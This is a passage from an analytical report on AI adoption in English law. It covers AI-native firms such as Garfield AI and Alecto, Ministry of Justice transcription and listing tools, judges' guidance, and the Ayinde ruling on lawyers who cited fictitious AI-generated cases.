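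Law firms' own reports have similar gaps. Clyde & Co's 90 per cent figure comes from a supplier's product launch, and Ambrogi does not say how often a lawyer must use Copilot to be counted as a user. No firm can tell how long a piece of work would have taken without AI unless it also does some comparable work without it. Firms also have less reason to announce that they have abandoned a tool than that they have bought one.

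Two former Mishcon de Reya lawyers founded Three Points Law, a small firm that advises start-ups and other growing technology companies. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, 2026) reports that a few senior lawyers do all the firm's work, relying heavily on Legora and similar AI tools. Simon Leaf, one of the founders, says the tools get "about 65–75%" of the way, and the lawyers supply the context and nuance that the tools miss. He also says a single lawyer at the firm can handle matters that would need three or four people at a big firm.

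Those two claims are consistent only if checking takes no time. If AI does 70 per cent of the work and the lawyer does the rest, one lawyer can do the work of 3.3. If checking takes another 10 per cent of the original time, the figure drops to 2.5. In the randomised trials, AI saved between 12 and 37 per cent of the time, which would let one lawyer do the work of 1.1 to 1.6. Some of the firm's advantage may therefore come from employing only experienced lawyers, who don't have to brief and correct a team of juniors.

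The firm has a good reason to use AI because its clients pay a fixed monthly retainer, so it benefits from any time it saves. Not every small firm finds the tools so useful. A lawyer from an independent consumer litigation firm complained in Legal Futures' *As rivals grow, SME firms need AI they can trust* (2026) that very little legal AI addresses the problems such firms face.

### How Garfield AI handles a small debt

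An AI-native law firm is designed from the start so that AI does much of the work and lawyers supervise it. The SRA authorised the first, Garfield AI, in 2025. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, created it to recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because going to court cost too much.

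Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* and Young's own podcast, Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, explain the process:

1. The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any written contract. Garfield checks that the debt qualifies, that the time limit for suing has not passed (usually six years) and, from company records, that the debtor is solvent. It also works out the interest.
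2. The user chooses between a polite reminder, which costs £2, and a formal letter before action, which costs £7.50. Garfield drafts it and the user checks the facts. The letter makes clear that Garfield is an AI system.
3. If the debtor replies with reasons for not paying, Garfield asks the user about them and drafts an answer.
4. If the debtor still won't pay, Garfield drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim, which set out the case. Once the user has approved and paid for them, it sends them to the court. This stage costs £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*.
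5. If the debtor ignores the claim, Garfield helps the user apply for default judgment. If the debtor admits the debt but wants more time, it helps the user respond. If the debtor defends the claim, it prepares the documents for trial.
6. At the hearing, the users speak for themselves or pay a barrister.

Garfield combines generative AI with an expert system, software that follows fixed rules written by specialists. Small debt claims suit this design because the court sets the order of the steps and what each document must contain. Long calls them "relatively closed problem spaces". Garfield has rejected users' attempts to bring other kinds of claim.

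The SRA also required limits. It said the system takes no step without the client's approval and cannot propose case law, which removes the most notorious source of hallucinations. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. At the launch, Young was checking every document himself and planned to check only a sample once he was confident in them. In July 2026, Wooff said Young was still reviewing the AI's work and dealing with unusual cases. The error rate from those checks would be better evidence of Garfield's reliability than any single victory in court.

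### What Garfield's first trial cost

Garfield won its first trial in May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees from a hospitality business, which counterclaimed. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* reported that she used Garfield for all the legal work before the trial, including four witness statements. A junior barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case for three hours at Wandsworth County Court. The judge awarded her the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim.

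The judgment is unreported, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*, so most of what is known about the case comes from Garfield and Li. Li said the main issues were whether there was an oral agreement and what its terms were. Such a dispute depends mainly on whom the judge believes, so Garfield's inability to cite cases would have mattered less than usual, and Li's advocacy probably mattered a lot.

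Taquidir paid about £400 for the service, while her opponent paid for a solicitor and a barrister, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026). The £400 can't be the whole cost of the case, because the court charges £455 to issue a claim of this size, according to the price list of JustClaim, a service that prepares claim documents. Wrigley Claydon's undated *Small Claims Court Fees* lists a further £346 for the hearing. At those rates, a claimant would need about £1,200 to reach the courtroom, two thirds of it for court fees. The winner can normally recover these fees from the loser but must pay them first. AI can't reduce them because the government sets them, so Sackman's ministry controls more of the price of a small claim than Garfield does.

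Garfield advertises itself as about ten times cheaper than a traditional law firm in its listing on the accounting platform Xero (Xero's *Garfield* (2026)). Whether that is true depends on the firm. The table compares Garfield's prices with those in Wards' undated *Pricing* and HJA's *Debt Recovery Pricing information for small businesses* (2021). The Garfield and Wards prices exclude VAT.

| Stage | Garfield | Wards | HJA |
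|---|---|---|---|
| Letter before action | £7.50 | £50 | £600 to £1,200, with first advice and document review |
| Drafting the claim | £50 | £75 | £600 to £1,200 |

Garfield charges about a seventh of Wards' price for a letter and two thirds of its price for claim documents. Wards offers its fixed fees only for simple, undisputed debts, whereas Garfield also handles disputed ones. HJA charges far more, but its fees cover a lawyer's time and advice. A business with a simple debt could therefore already get cheap help from an ordinary solicitor, and Garfield's low prices matter most when the debtor disputes the claim.

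By mid-2026, users had started more than 600 claims, and Garfield said it had "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000, or about £830 per claim. If every user had paid £400, the firm would have taken in £240,000, too little to pay its launch team of about 15. It has angel investors, so its current prices may not cover its costs.

This is still one of the better examples of AI giving people legal help they would otherwise have gone without. Young says the Wandsworth case would not have been brought without Garfield, because Taquidir couldn't afford lawyers, and that it created work for the lawyers on both sides. The £7,000 only moved from one business to another. The economy gains if small businesses take on more work because they trust that customers will pay. The £500,000 is a tiny start on a problem that Young puts at £6bn a year or more. Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*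 adds that cheaper litigation may increase the number of claims the courts have to hear.

### The new firms of late 2026

Three more AI-native firms announced large plans for England in the last weeks of 2026.

| Firm | What it has done | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Alecto, conveyancing | Raised £15m; joined the panels of 65 mortgage lenders | To be the UK's leading provider of property legal services in 2027; to launch abroad |
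| Manifest, American, business immigration | Raised $60m; made its first UK hire | A London office; 40 offices and more than 100 jurisdictions within a year |
| Lina Law, European, advice on deals | Raised €900,000; opened in Brussels | To apply for an English licence in 2027 |

Alecto is the furthest along in using AI. Its software reads documents and chases the other parties in a house move, while a human conveyancer makes the important decisions. Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*, reported Alecto's claims of £6m in annualised revenue, more than £1bn of property transactions and growth from three staff in January to 85. But Rose also checked the records of HM Land Registry, which registers who owns land, and found that Alecto made 23 applications in October, compared with 10,396 by ONP Solicitors.

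Alecto's revenue of £6m a year is £500,000 a month. If it charges £2,000 per transaction, which is an assumption, it would need 250 transactions a month to earn that. Some of the gap could have an innocent explanation. The buyer's conveyancer usually makes the application, so the count leaves out most work for sellers, and a purchase can take months to reach that stage. Alecto may also be counting fees on cases it has opened but not finished. Even so, 23 is far below 250, and a much higher number of applications in 2027 would be the best evidence that the revenue figure was sound. The £6m is also only about £71,000 for each of Alecto's 85 employees, so the firm cannot yet use AI to do without people.

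Manifest's only presence in Britain so far is one announced appointment. Rose (2026), in *AI-native US firm opening in London as part of global expansion*, reported that the company has hired Sophy King, who is not a qualified lawyer, to run its international immigration business. She expects the Immigration Advice Authority to regulate the UK operation. The company's founder said revenue had grown tenfold in 2026 but gave no figures. Investors valued the company at $750m, according to Baker and Ochsner (2026), in *AI Legal Firm Manifest OS Raises Funds at $750 Million Value*, and more than 100 lawyers work under its brand.

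Lina's technology company is already incorporated in the UK, and one of its founders, Franck-Victor Laurant, hopes to turn it into an English law firm. He told Hilborne, in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* (2026), that this is "much easier" in England and Wales than in Belgium, because English rules allow an alternative business structure (ABS), a law firm that non-lawyers can own. This supports the Ministry of Justice's view that an open legal market attracts new kinds of business, although Lina has not yet applied for an ABS licence.

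Two other AI-native conveyancers, Keith and Farringdon, have launched, according to Legal Futures' *AI-native conveyancing* (2026). James Sutton, the founder of another new firm, Carta Law, predicts that AI-native firms could make up 75 per cent of the legal market within three years (Cox, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). Nothing these entrants have achieved suggests such fast growth. The prediction could still come true nominally if established firms adopted AI so thoroughly that they called themselves AI-native.

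### Billing, turnover and jobs

Hourly billing has declined most at the new firms. Garfield charges by the document, Three Points Law by the month and the American firm Norm Law by the deal. But Pierson Ferdinand, an American firm whose partners use AI and which has no associates (the qualified lawyers below partner), still bills mostly by the hour. Its founder Michael Pierson told Wooff that most clients accept this because its rates are lower. A firm can therefore pass on some of the benefit of AI to clients while still billing by the hour. Fixed fees also predate generative AI, and a new firm may offer them mainly to stand out.

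Turnover is a poor measure of AI's effect on law firms. It can rise because a firm raised its rates or won a big case, and it can fall because AI made the work cheaper or because clients now do more of it themselves, as Harris-Davison reported.

AI might affect the recruitment of junior lawyers first, because it does the work they used to learn on. Legal Cheek's *Barrister says that AI will completely destroy the legal profession* (December 2025) attributed a fall in recruitment largely to the growth of solicitor apprenticeships, in which school-leavers train while they work, and concluded that AI did not yet seem to affect hiring in corporate law. That was a year ago, and large firms often recruit trainees about two years before they start, so figures from 2025 partly reflect decisions made when AI models were much weaker.

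The new firms disagree about whether they need junior lawyers. Pierson says AI now produces the first drafts and summaries that associates used to charge for. Norm Law keeps its associates because its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, thinks a firm loses the efficiency of AI if partners have to manage the AI's work directly. Canadian Lawyer reported that firms in Canada have run into this problem, because drafts arrive faster but the number of senior people who can approve them stays the same. If Schmidtberger is right, firms will still hire associates, but more to check and improve drafts than to write them.

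Job cuts have so far been easier to link to AI among support staff than among lawyers. In November 2025 the City firm Clifford Chance began cutting about 10 per cent of its London business services staff and gave its growing use of AI as one reason. But it was also moving work to cheaper offices abroad, which could explain some of the cuts. Firms also have a reason to blame technology, since it sounds better to clients than weak demand. Stronger evidence that AI is replacing staff would be a firm that needs fewer people for the same amount of work and hasn't moved that work elsewhere.

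### Susskind's argument about judgement

Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and law for 45 years, thinks lawyers are wrong to expect their judgement to protect them. *Susskind* (Rose, 2026) sets out his argument, which comes from a new edition of his book *The Future of Law*. Lawyers often ask him how a machine could ever exercise judgement. He compares asking whether AI has judgement to asking whether submarines can swim, and says these lawyers are confusing a process with an outcome. In his view, judgement is how human beings deal with uncertainty, and clients want the uncertainty dealt with by whatever process.

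Susskind says machines can "manifestly and absolutely" handle uncertainty. They learn from vast amounts of data, while a lawyer relies on the cases of one career. He expects that by the early 2030s most legal AI will need no human supervision, and that a person checking it will more often make the result worse than better. He thinks successful legal businesses will build AI systems instead of giving advice themselves.

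He is right that clients have no reason to pay for a human process if a machine gets better results. The trial on default judgments offers some early support, since the AI alone was nearly as accurate as the students who used it. But learning to handle uncertainty well requires feedback, which lawyers get less often than, say, weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. A lawyer who advises a client to settle usually never finds out what a judge would have decided, and a weak clause in a contract does no harm unless the parties end up in a dispute. Training data contains much more about what lawyers advised than about whether the advice was good, so adding more of the same data won't correct the imbalance.

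This makes it hard to know when it is safe to stop supervising. Raj Panasar, the founder of LawFairy, argues in Legal Futures' *Generative AI a "systemic risk" to legal sector* (2026) that partners learned to spot a trainee's mistakes from thin citations and clumsy drafting, whereas AI writes just as fluently when it is wrong. Panasar has an interest in this argument because LawFairy uses fixed decision rules to compete with generative AI, but the Ashurst trial also found that experts often mistook AI drafts for human work. Ward-Brennan (2026) warns in *City law firms 'sleepwalking into a crisis' over AI overreliance* that these firms treat AI as an authority instead of a collaborator.

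Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, predicts that AI may lead to a smaller, better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges who supervise it, and he thinks they should train without it (Hilborne, 2026, *Sales*). This is probably the best reply to Susskind. It gives a reason to keep some excellent lawyers for as long as nobody can measure AI's judgement directly, but not to keep as many lawyers as there are now.

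### Investment in lawtech

Investors are putting more money into British lawtech but backing fewer companies. LawtechUK expects funding to pass £400m in 2026, which would be a record, according to Law360's *Funding For Legal Tech Sector On Track To Top £400M In 2026*. That is nearly three times the £139.6m that TheCityUK reported for 2024, although the two may define the sector differently. Investors may now know which products work, or a few large deals may account for most of the total.

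Much of the world's investment in legal technology goes to companies outside Britain. Legal technology start-ups raised more than $2.4bn in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *For $500, an AI Beat 2 Lawyers in UK Court*. Legora and the American company Harvey took nearly half of the sector's funding in the first quarter of 2026 (Law360's *Legal Tech & AI*). Fieldfisher and Addleshaw Goddard chose these suppliers, so part of their AI spending goes abroad.

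Figures for lawtech investment miss a good deal of the sector's spending on AI because law firms also spend heavily themselves. A&O Shearman's $1.1bn averages $220m (about £165m) a year, roughly 40 per cent of the £400m expected for all British lawtech companies.

### Whether the tools favour other countries' law

Sackman's fear that the big platforms steer contracts towards other countries' law is partly about where those platforms come from. The largest AI developers have all recently started to sell directly to lawyers. Ambrogi lists products from four American companies: Anthropic's Claude for Legal in May 2026, Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August, OpenAI's Astra for Law in September and Microsoft's Copilot for Legal in October.

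Two of these products appear to have begun with American practice. OpenAI is working with firms including Sullivan & Cromwell, Latham & Watkins and Ropes & Gray, according to *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, with early access for select firms* (Lewallen, 2026). All three are American, though they also have London offices that advise on English law. Microsoft's partners for legal research include Bloomberg Law, Trellis and Courtroom5, which mainly serve the American market. Its list at launch did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, whose databases are standard in English firms, but Microsoft says it will add more partners.

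An AI tool with few English sources will not necessarily default to American law. English statutes and many judgments are free to read online, so a model can learn a lot of English law without a publisher's licence, though commentary and good standard contracts are harder to get. The tool's default also depends on who is using it. Sackman raised the problem of American defaults with City lawyers, who are probably the users it affects least, because Copilot can draft from their firm's own approved forms, which will normally name English law. A company lawyer in Dubai who has no such forms depends much more on what the model learned in training.

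Sackman offered no measurement of the problem. Microsoft has published its own scores for the fluency, conciseness and relevance of Copilot's edits, and the share users kept, but no results from an independent legal benchmark. None of those scores would show whether the edits favour one country's law.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by asking each product to draft the same 200 contracts between companies in different countries, leaving out the governing law, and counting which law it chose. They would then need to compare the results with experienced lawyers' choices for the same deals, because only a difference from normal practice would suggest a bias. New York law, for example, is a sensible choice for two companies in New York.

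They should also read the clauses, because a contract can name English law and still contain American drafting. An American contract might require a party to use "best efforts", where English lawyers would normally write "best endeavours", a phrase that English judges have interpreted many times. The less familiar wording gives the parties more to argue about. If the test found a bias, suppliers could fix much of it by having users specify the governing law before the tool starts drafting.

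## AI in use in the courts and the Ministry of Justice

Sackman's fear of a two-tier system of advanced firms and analogue courts was only partly justified when she voiced it. Judges in England and Wales have had an AI assistant since April 2025, and judges who hear immigration appeals now use AI transcription nationwide. But in early 2026 courts were still scheduling cases on spreadsheets. The ministry's most widely used specialist AI tool is not in the courts but in the probation service, which supervises offenders in the community.

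### The action plan and the tools built since

Most of these tools are part of the Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025), which covers courts, tribunals, prisons and probation for three years from April 2025. The ministry promised better data and computer systems, AI in daily work, and investment in staff and in links with the legal sector. The plan is to scan the market for promising tools, pilot them, and scale up the ones that prove useful. The first year was for foundations and pilots, the second is for scaling, and by the third the ministry wants the tools to work together across the system. All of this is subject to funding.

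The table combines ministers' announcements with the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a tracker with figures up to 14 September 2026.

| Tool | What it does | Who checks the output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Transcribe | Transcribes and summarises probation meetings | Probation officer | Routine use |
| Judicial Transcribe | Turns hearings and spoken decisions into notes | Judge | Routine use for immigration appeals |
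| Copilot Chat | Summarises documents and helps with administration | Judge | Available to judges |
| Magistrates' court tool | Transcribes material and summarises judgments | District judge or legal adviser | On trial in February 2026 |
| Listing tools | Help to schedule criminal cases | Judge and listing officer | On trial at selected courts |
| Crown Court legal assistants | Would help with research and case analysis | Not announced | Proposed |
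| AI mediation | Would help two sides to settle | Not announced | No project in the tracker |

Transcription is the most advanced use. Speech recognition software turns a recording into text, and a language model turns the text into structured notes. Judicial Transcribe began as a 12-week pilot in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal for immigration appeals, and was in national use there by September 2026. The ministry says the tool is speeding up the preparation of decisions, but gives no figures.

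The tool suits this tribunal because its judges must write up their decisions. If a judge spends one day hearing two appeals and another writing the decisions, and transcription cuts the writing time by a quarter, the work takes 1.75 days instead of 2. The judge can then decide about 14 per cent more appeals. But in a Crown Court trial, the jury gives its verdict without reasons, and a judge who saves two hours on notes during a five-day trial still uses the courtroom for five days.

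AI case summaries for judges are at an earlier stage than Sackman's speech implied. She said the ministry was adopting them, but its tracker lists no such tool in routine use. Judges can, however, summarise documents with Microsoft's Copilot Chat. In September 2025 a tax tribunal issued the first published ruling in England and Wales in which a judge acknowledged help from Copilot, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research. The judge used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but made every evaluation personally. Justice secretary Lammy said in a February 2026 speech, *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, that the ministry was also piloting a tool for magistrates' courts.

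Some of the best evidence on summaries comes from the Home Office, which gave asylum caseworkers AI summaries of interviews. Sargeant reports that these caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster than a comparison group, though they reported their own times. Some saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. A judge would need those references even more. If a summary leaves out the one email that helps a tenant's case, the judge would find out only by reading the emails, which would take up most of the time saved.

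The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, is due to get AI legal assistants that do not exist yet. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reported in June 2026 that the ministry would develop them with legal experts and AI companies. Dunton (2026), in *Lammy*, explained that they must first pass tests in highly controlled environments. The announcement did not specify whether prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges would all have the same assistant. If only one side had it, the assistant could make trials quicker but less fair.

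The listing tools are closer to use. Listing means deciding when, where and before which judge a court will hear a case. In February Lammy announced a pilot of J-AI, an assistant that would flag cases that need attention, estimate how long each will take and find room to hear more. Judges would still make the decisions. The ministry has since begun testing data-driven listing at selected criminal courts.

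AI mediation, which Sackman mentioned in City AM as a benefit to the public, is the least developed use. The closest the action plan comes is a chatbot for parents who disagree about arrangements for their children. It uses the government's website to explain how they might settle without going to court. It can direct them to a mediator but does not mediate. The ministry hopes AI could "eventually" nudge the parties to a dispute towards a fair settlement, with a human judge still available to make the final decision.

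A mediator hears both sides and looks for terms that each could accept, while a chatbot advising one person works from a single account and may strengthen it. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that the tools litigants use in family cases could undermine attempts "to de-escalate conflict". An official mediation tool would need to support those attempts. One test would be whether its settlements last as often as those reached with human mediators.

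### How the ministry arrived at 25,000 hours

In his February speech, Lammy said that Justice Transcribe had transcribed over 150,000 meetings and saved more than 25,000 hours. The ministry did not measure those hours. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), which came out on the day of the speech, shows that officials took the number of meetings from the software's usage records and multiplied it by ten minutes, a "broad operational assumption" supplied by a team in the prison and probation service:

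150,000 meetings × 10 minutes = 1.5 million minutes = 25,000 hours.

Officials call the result "an illustrative estimate only". It has no comparison group and does not account for meeting length or summary quality. If the number of meetings doubles, the estimated saving doubles too, even if officers are spending longer correcting the notes. According to a later edition of the ministry's data, the same method gave a saving of 200,000 hours for 1.2 million meetings by late July. For the 1.5 million meetings counted by mid-September, it would give 250,000 hours.

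In June the ministry announced that the tool could free up 18,750 calendar days a year. This appears to be the 450,000 hours forecast in the June edition of the data, divided into 24-hour days. The same forecast equals 60,000 working days of 7.5 hours, so the ministry's choice of unit makes the saving look smaller. It amounts to about one working week a year for each of the roughly 12,000 probation officers who have the tool. That would be well worth having, but the figure comes from a model and nobody has observed the saving.

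The tool may still save about ten minutes per meeting. In the early pilots, the ministry reported that time spent on notes fell by half, so an officer who used to spend 20 minutes writing up a meeting would save ten. The action plan does not explain how the pilots measured this. Officers gave the tool an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 in more than 63,000 in-app reviews, though the ministry cautions that those who leave ratings may not represent all users.

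In the evidence Sargeant collected on similar tools, time savings range from none to large. When Hertfordshire police tried AI-generated witness statements, checking and correcting them took up any time saved. Social care staff who used a tool called Magic Notes reported spending 35 to 41 per cent less time on written administration, but the supplier commissioned the study, which had no comparison group. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers and senior staff at 17 local authorities. Almost all the social workers said transcription helped, but some found that managers came to expect longer and more detailed assessments, which took up the time saved.

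The ministry could have tested its transcription tool more rigorously by comparing how long probation officers spent on records in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, where it piloted the tool first, with how long officers in other areas spent over the same months. It can still do this if it kept the data. A new trial would be harder because every probation officer now has the tool.

Courts rely on notes that other public servants write, so accuracy matters as well as time. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of transcription was "impacting the integrity of written documents". The law reform charity JUSTICE is concerned about harmful hallucinations and the deletion of the original audio. Without the recording, a parent who denies having said something cannot prove that the note is wrong. An offender could face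 the same problem if a probation officer's notes end up in a report to a sentencing judge, a use of AI that the ministry is now piloting.

### Whether people get the help they need

Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic, mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the UK's justice system. Twenty-seven were live, and 22 of those had no public evaluation. She also assessed 48 British studies and rated only nine as strong evidence. Thirty-one of the 48 dealt mainly with the system's efficiency and effectiveness, and 26 did not look at what happened to users.

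None of the studies followed people whose cases AI had helped to sort, advise on or decide. For Judicial Transcribe, such a study might record how long people waited for a decision, how often judges had to correct the notes and how many decisions a higher tribunal overturned. The tool could do well on the first measure and badly on the other two. The ministry promised in its action plan to track the outcomes it cares about, along with accuracy, satisfaction and time saved, but so far its tracker mostly shows how widely it has introduced each tool.

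Sargeant's review covers only public material, and she accepts that organisations may have evaluated tools privately. A private evaluation may be enough for the ministry to decide whether to buy a tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants to challenge a decision the tool influenced.

She found a similar gap around human checking, the safeguard that ministers and judges rely on most. Developers say that a person reviews the output of 17 tools and that nobody reviews the output of ten. It is unclear whether anyone checks the other 18. No evaluation of a tool in use in the UK tested whether the checking works. In the American trial on default judgments, reviewers accepted some of the assistant's mistakes, so judges and officials may also miss some.

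The ministry does not appear to have published a reply to the review. In September its transparency records for both transcription tools were still in progress. Researchers outside the ministry are running a randomised trial of Housing Helper, a chatbot that gives housing advice. The trial should provide some better evidence, and they expect results in spring 2027.

### What the judges allow

Judges set their own rules on AI because they are independent of the ministry. Their current guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), replaced a version only six months old. According to the judiciary's announcement, the new version tells judges not to enter private information into public AI tools and expands the warnings about bias and hallucination. It describes AI as potentially helpful for summaries and administration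 but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin.

Courts differ in this from City firms, whose lawyers do use AI for research. There is good reason for the difference, because the other side can object to a barrister's misstatement of the law before the judge decides, but the parties may not discover an error in the judge's own research until they read the judgment. They then have to pay for an appeal.

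Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, set out the judiciary's wider position in October 2026, a month before he was due to become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use and remain fully accountable for it. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web. Judges have piloted AI for summaries, transcription, redaction and chronologies, partly to find out how much checking its output needs. Rose gives no results from these pilots.

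Birss uses Copilot to look for inconsistencies in his draft judgments, according to Sargeant. This is a sensible place to start because mistakes do little harm. If Copilot flags a problem that isn't there, the judge loses a minute, and if it misses one, the draft is no worse than before.

His predecessor, Sir Geoffrey Vos, sounded much more like Sackman. In August 2026 he told an audience in New South Wales that practitioners had "no choice but wholeheartedly to embrace and adopt" AI (Neilson, 2026). Vos was talking about lawyers and Birss about judges, so they may disagree less than they appear to. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and the most senior judge in England and Wales, wants AI to do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", the Law Gazette reported in June.

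### People who represent themselves

Carr also told a House of Lords committee that judges had found submissions by people who represent themselves "more helpful" when they had used AI. This is encouraging, since a judge otherwise has to find the legal point in a muddled account. But the evidence is judges' impressions rather than measurements. The people who use AI may also be better organised or more confident writers, in which case their submissions would have been clearer anyway.

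In research published by JUSTICE in September 2026, one in six people with a legal problem turned to AI for advice. People also use chatbots for emotional support and to check their lawyers' work (Hilborne, 2026, *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*). They do not always give the tools enough information. Jones reported that Sargeant's review covered more than 3,800 questions that over 1,000 people had put to a legal tool built on GPT-4, and that 70 per cent included no facts about the person's situation. A tenant who asks "Can my landlord evict me?" without mentioning the type of tenancy or the notice received will get a general answer at best. Newer models are better at asking for missing details, so this problem may be shrinking.

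Vos expects AI to bring the courts many more claims. In February 2026 he warned that people could now turn personal grievances and large sets of documents into arguable claims at no cost, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts must prepare for a surge in AI-generated claims*. He thinks the courts will need AI to cope.

Vos and Carr could both be right, because Carr was describing the quality of each submission and Vos the number of claims. If AI brings 20 per cent more claims and each takes a judge 10 per cent less time, the total workload rises by 8 per cent (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If clearer writing saves 20 per cent of the time on each claim, the workload falls by 4 per cent. Longer submissions, which chatbots make easy to produce, would increase it again. Birss has been considering a page limit for people who represent themselves, according to a Legal Futures headline from October.

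The share of people without lawyers has risen in American federal courts, but nobody seems to have published a comparable count for England and Wales that separates out AI use. The courts could start one cheaply by asking on the claim form whether the person used AI, then recording the length of the papers and the judge's time for a sample of cases. More claims would not necessarily be a bad result, because some would come from people with good cases who could not have brought them before. Giving those people access to justice means more work for the courts.

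### What holds the courts back

Shortages of money and staff, along with old systems, seem to limit the courts' use of AI more than judges' caution does. In the action plan, the ministry made both the expansion of the tribunal transcription pilot and software that reads paper forms "subject to funding". If caution were the main obstacle, one would expect to find finished tools that judges had not yet approved. This evidence is incomplete, since nobody records the tools that developers never built because they expected judges to refuse them.

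The courts service still processes more than eight million paper forms a year, and staff spend significant time uploading and reviewing them by hand. The ministry admits to "significant infrastructure gaps", and 36 per cent of its staff lack confidence with digital tools. An AI summary is of little use to a judge if half the file is on paper or in another system.

In the criminal courts the shortage is mainly of capacity to hold trials. About 38,000 Crown Court cases were waiting in 2019, and by the end of 2025 the number had reached 80,200. Lammy gave these projections for 2035:

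| What the government does | Crown Court cases waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 200,000 |
| Invests more | About 174,000 |
| Invests more and reforms the courts, with more trials by judge alone | About 87,000 |

He said greater efficiency would reduce the backlog further but gave no figure. By his own account, then, most of the improvement would come from changing how courts try cases. AI also had a small share of his spending plans. He announced just over £12m extra for it in 2026–27, less than 0.5% of the £2.78bn budget for courts and tribunals. That budget included £287m for repairs and digital upgrades to their buildings.

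AI could still add some capacity if it improves listing. A trial "cracks" when it ends without a hearing, often because the defendant pleads guilty at the last minute, and the courtroom may then stand empty. Carr hopes that AI will in time predict which cases will crack. If a courtroom loses one day in ten this way and better predictions recover a third of those days, it gains nearly 4 per cent more hearing time. The courtroom would not gain this time if the prison van is late or no barrister is free, problems Lammy also named.

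Lawyers' groups have made much the same point. Andrew Thomas KC of the Criminal Bar Association told the Law Gazette that enthusiasm for AI must not lead to "blowing the precious MoJ budget on technology". He cited the troubled introduction of the Common Platform, the criminal courts' computer system. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, said technology could not replace funding and extra court staff.

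The City litigator in Sackman's example would rarely appear in the Crown Court. Large commercial disputes go to the Business and Property Courts, and the ministry's tracker lists no AI tool designed for them. Those courts are getting ordinary software instead, a new High Court digital system that will cost more than £20m. Such software may help more than AI at first. Lammy said cases that start on the ministry's online services for money and damages claims move through their early stages three times faster, though simpler claims may be more likely to start online.

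These courts have also had a disappointing experience with an earlier kind of AI, which sorts documents for disclosure by learning from lawyers' decisions. In a 2020 report on a trial of new disclosure methods, including this software, 85 per cent of the lawyers who responded said the trial had not saved costs and about 71 per cent said it had increased the burden on the courts. Sargeant treats these answers with caution because the lawyers chose whether to respond and the survey did not assess the software separately. She thinks the software's benefits also depended on how familiar judges were with it and how many lawyers used it.

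## Court and regulator records of AI errors

Courts also provide the best public record of how AI goes wrong in legal work, because judges publish their reasons. The leading English judgment is *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), from June 2025. It dealt with two unrelated cases in which lawyers had cited false authorities (authorities are the earlier cases and legislation that support an argument). Dame Victoria Sharp, then president of the High Court's King's Bench Division, sat with a second judge to decide what should happen to the lawyers.

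### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to give him temporary housing while it reviewed his case. A pupil (trainee) barrister drafted his claim for Haringey Law Centre, a charity, and cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, El Gendi, carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone during a review, when the Act says only that it "may".

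On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor told the law centre that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The centre asked the barrister for copies, but she never sent any. She drafted a reply that referred to "cosmetic errors", and the centre sent it after changing only "me" and "I" to "we". In April Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

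The barrister told Ritchie that she had dragged El Gendi into the document from her own list of researched cases. He rejected this because the case does not exist, so she could not have researched it. She denied using AI, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in her internet search results without realising what they were. By then she had deleted the list, on the advice of a senior colleague.

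The other case was an £89.4m claim by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank and a related company. His side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist, including one attributed to the judge, Mrs Justice Dias. Many of the others were real but irrelevant, or lacked the passages quoted from them. The judge noticed the problem and had an assistant check the list. Al-Haroun admitted that he had done the research himself, partly with public AI tools. His solicitor admitted relying on it without checking, and the solicitor's barrister told the court that this conduct "could not be worse".

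### What the court decided

Sharp did not ban AI from legal research, but she held that lawyers who use it must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the government's legislation website or the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's research have the same duty. *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, an academic article on the judgment, describes this as a middle course between banning AI and endorsing it uncritically.

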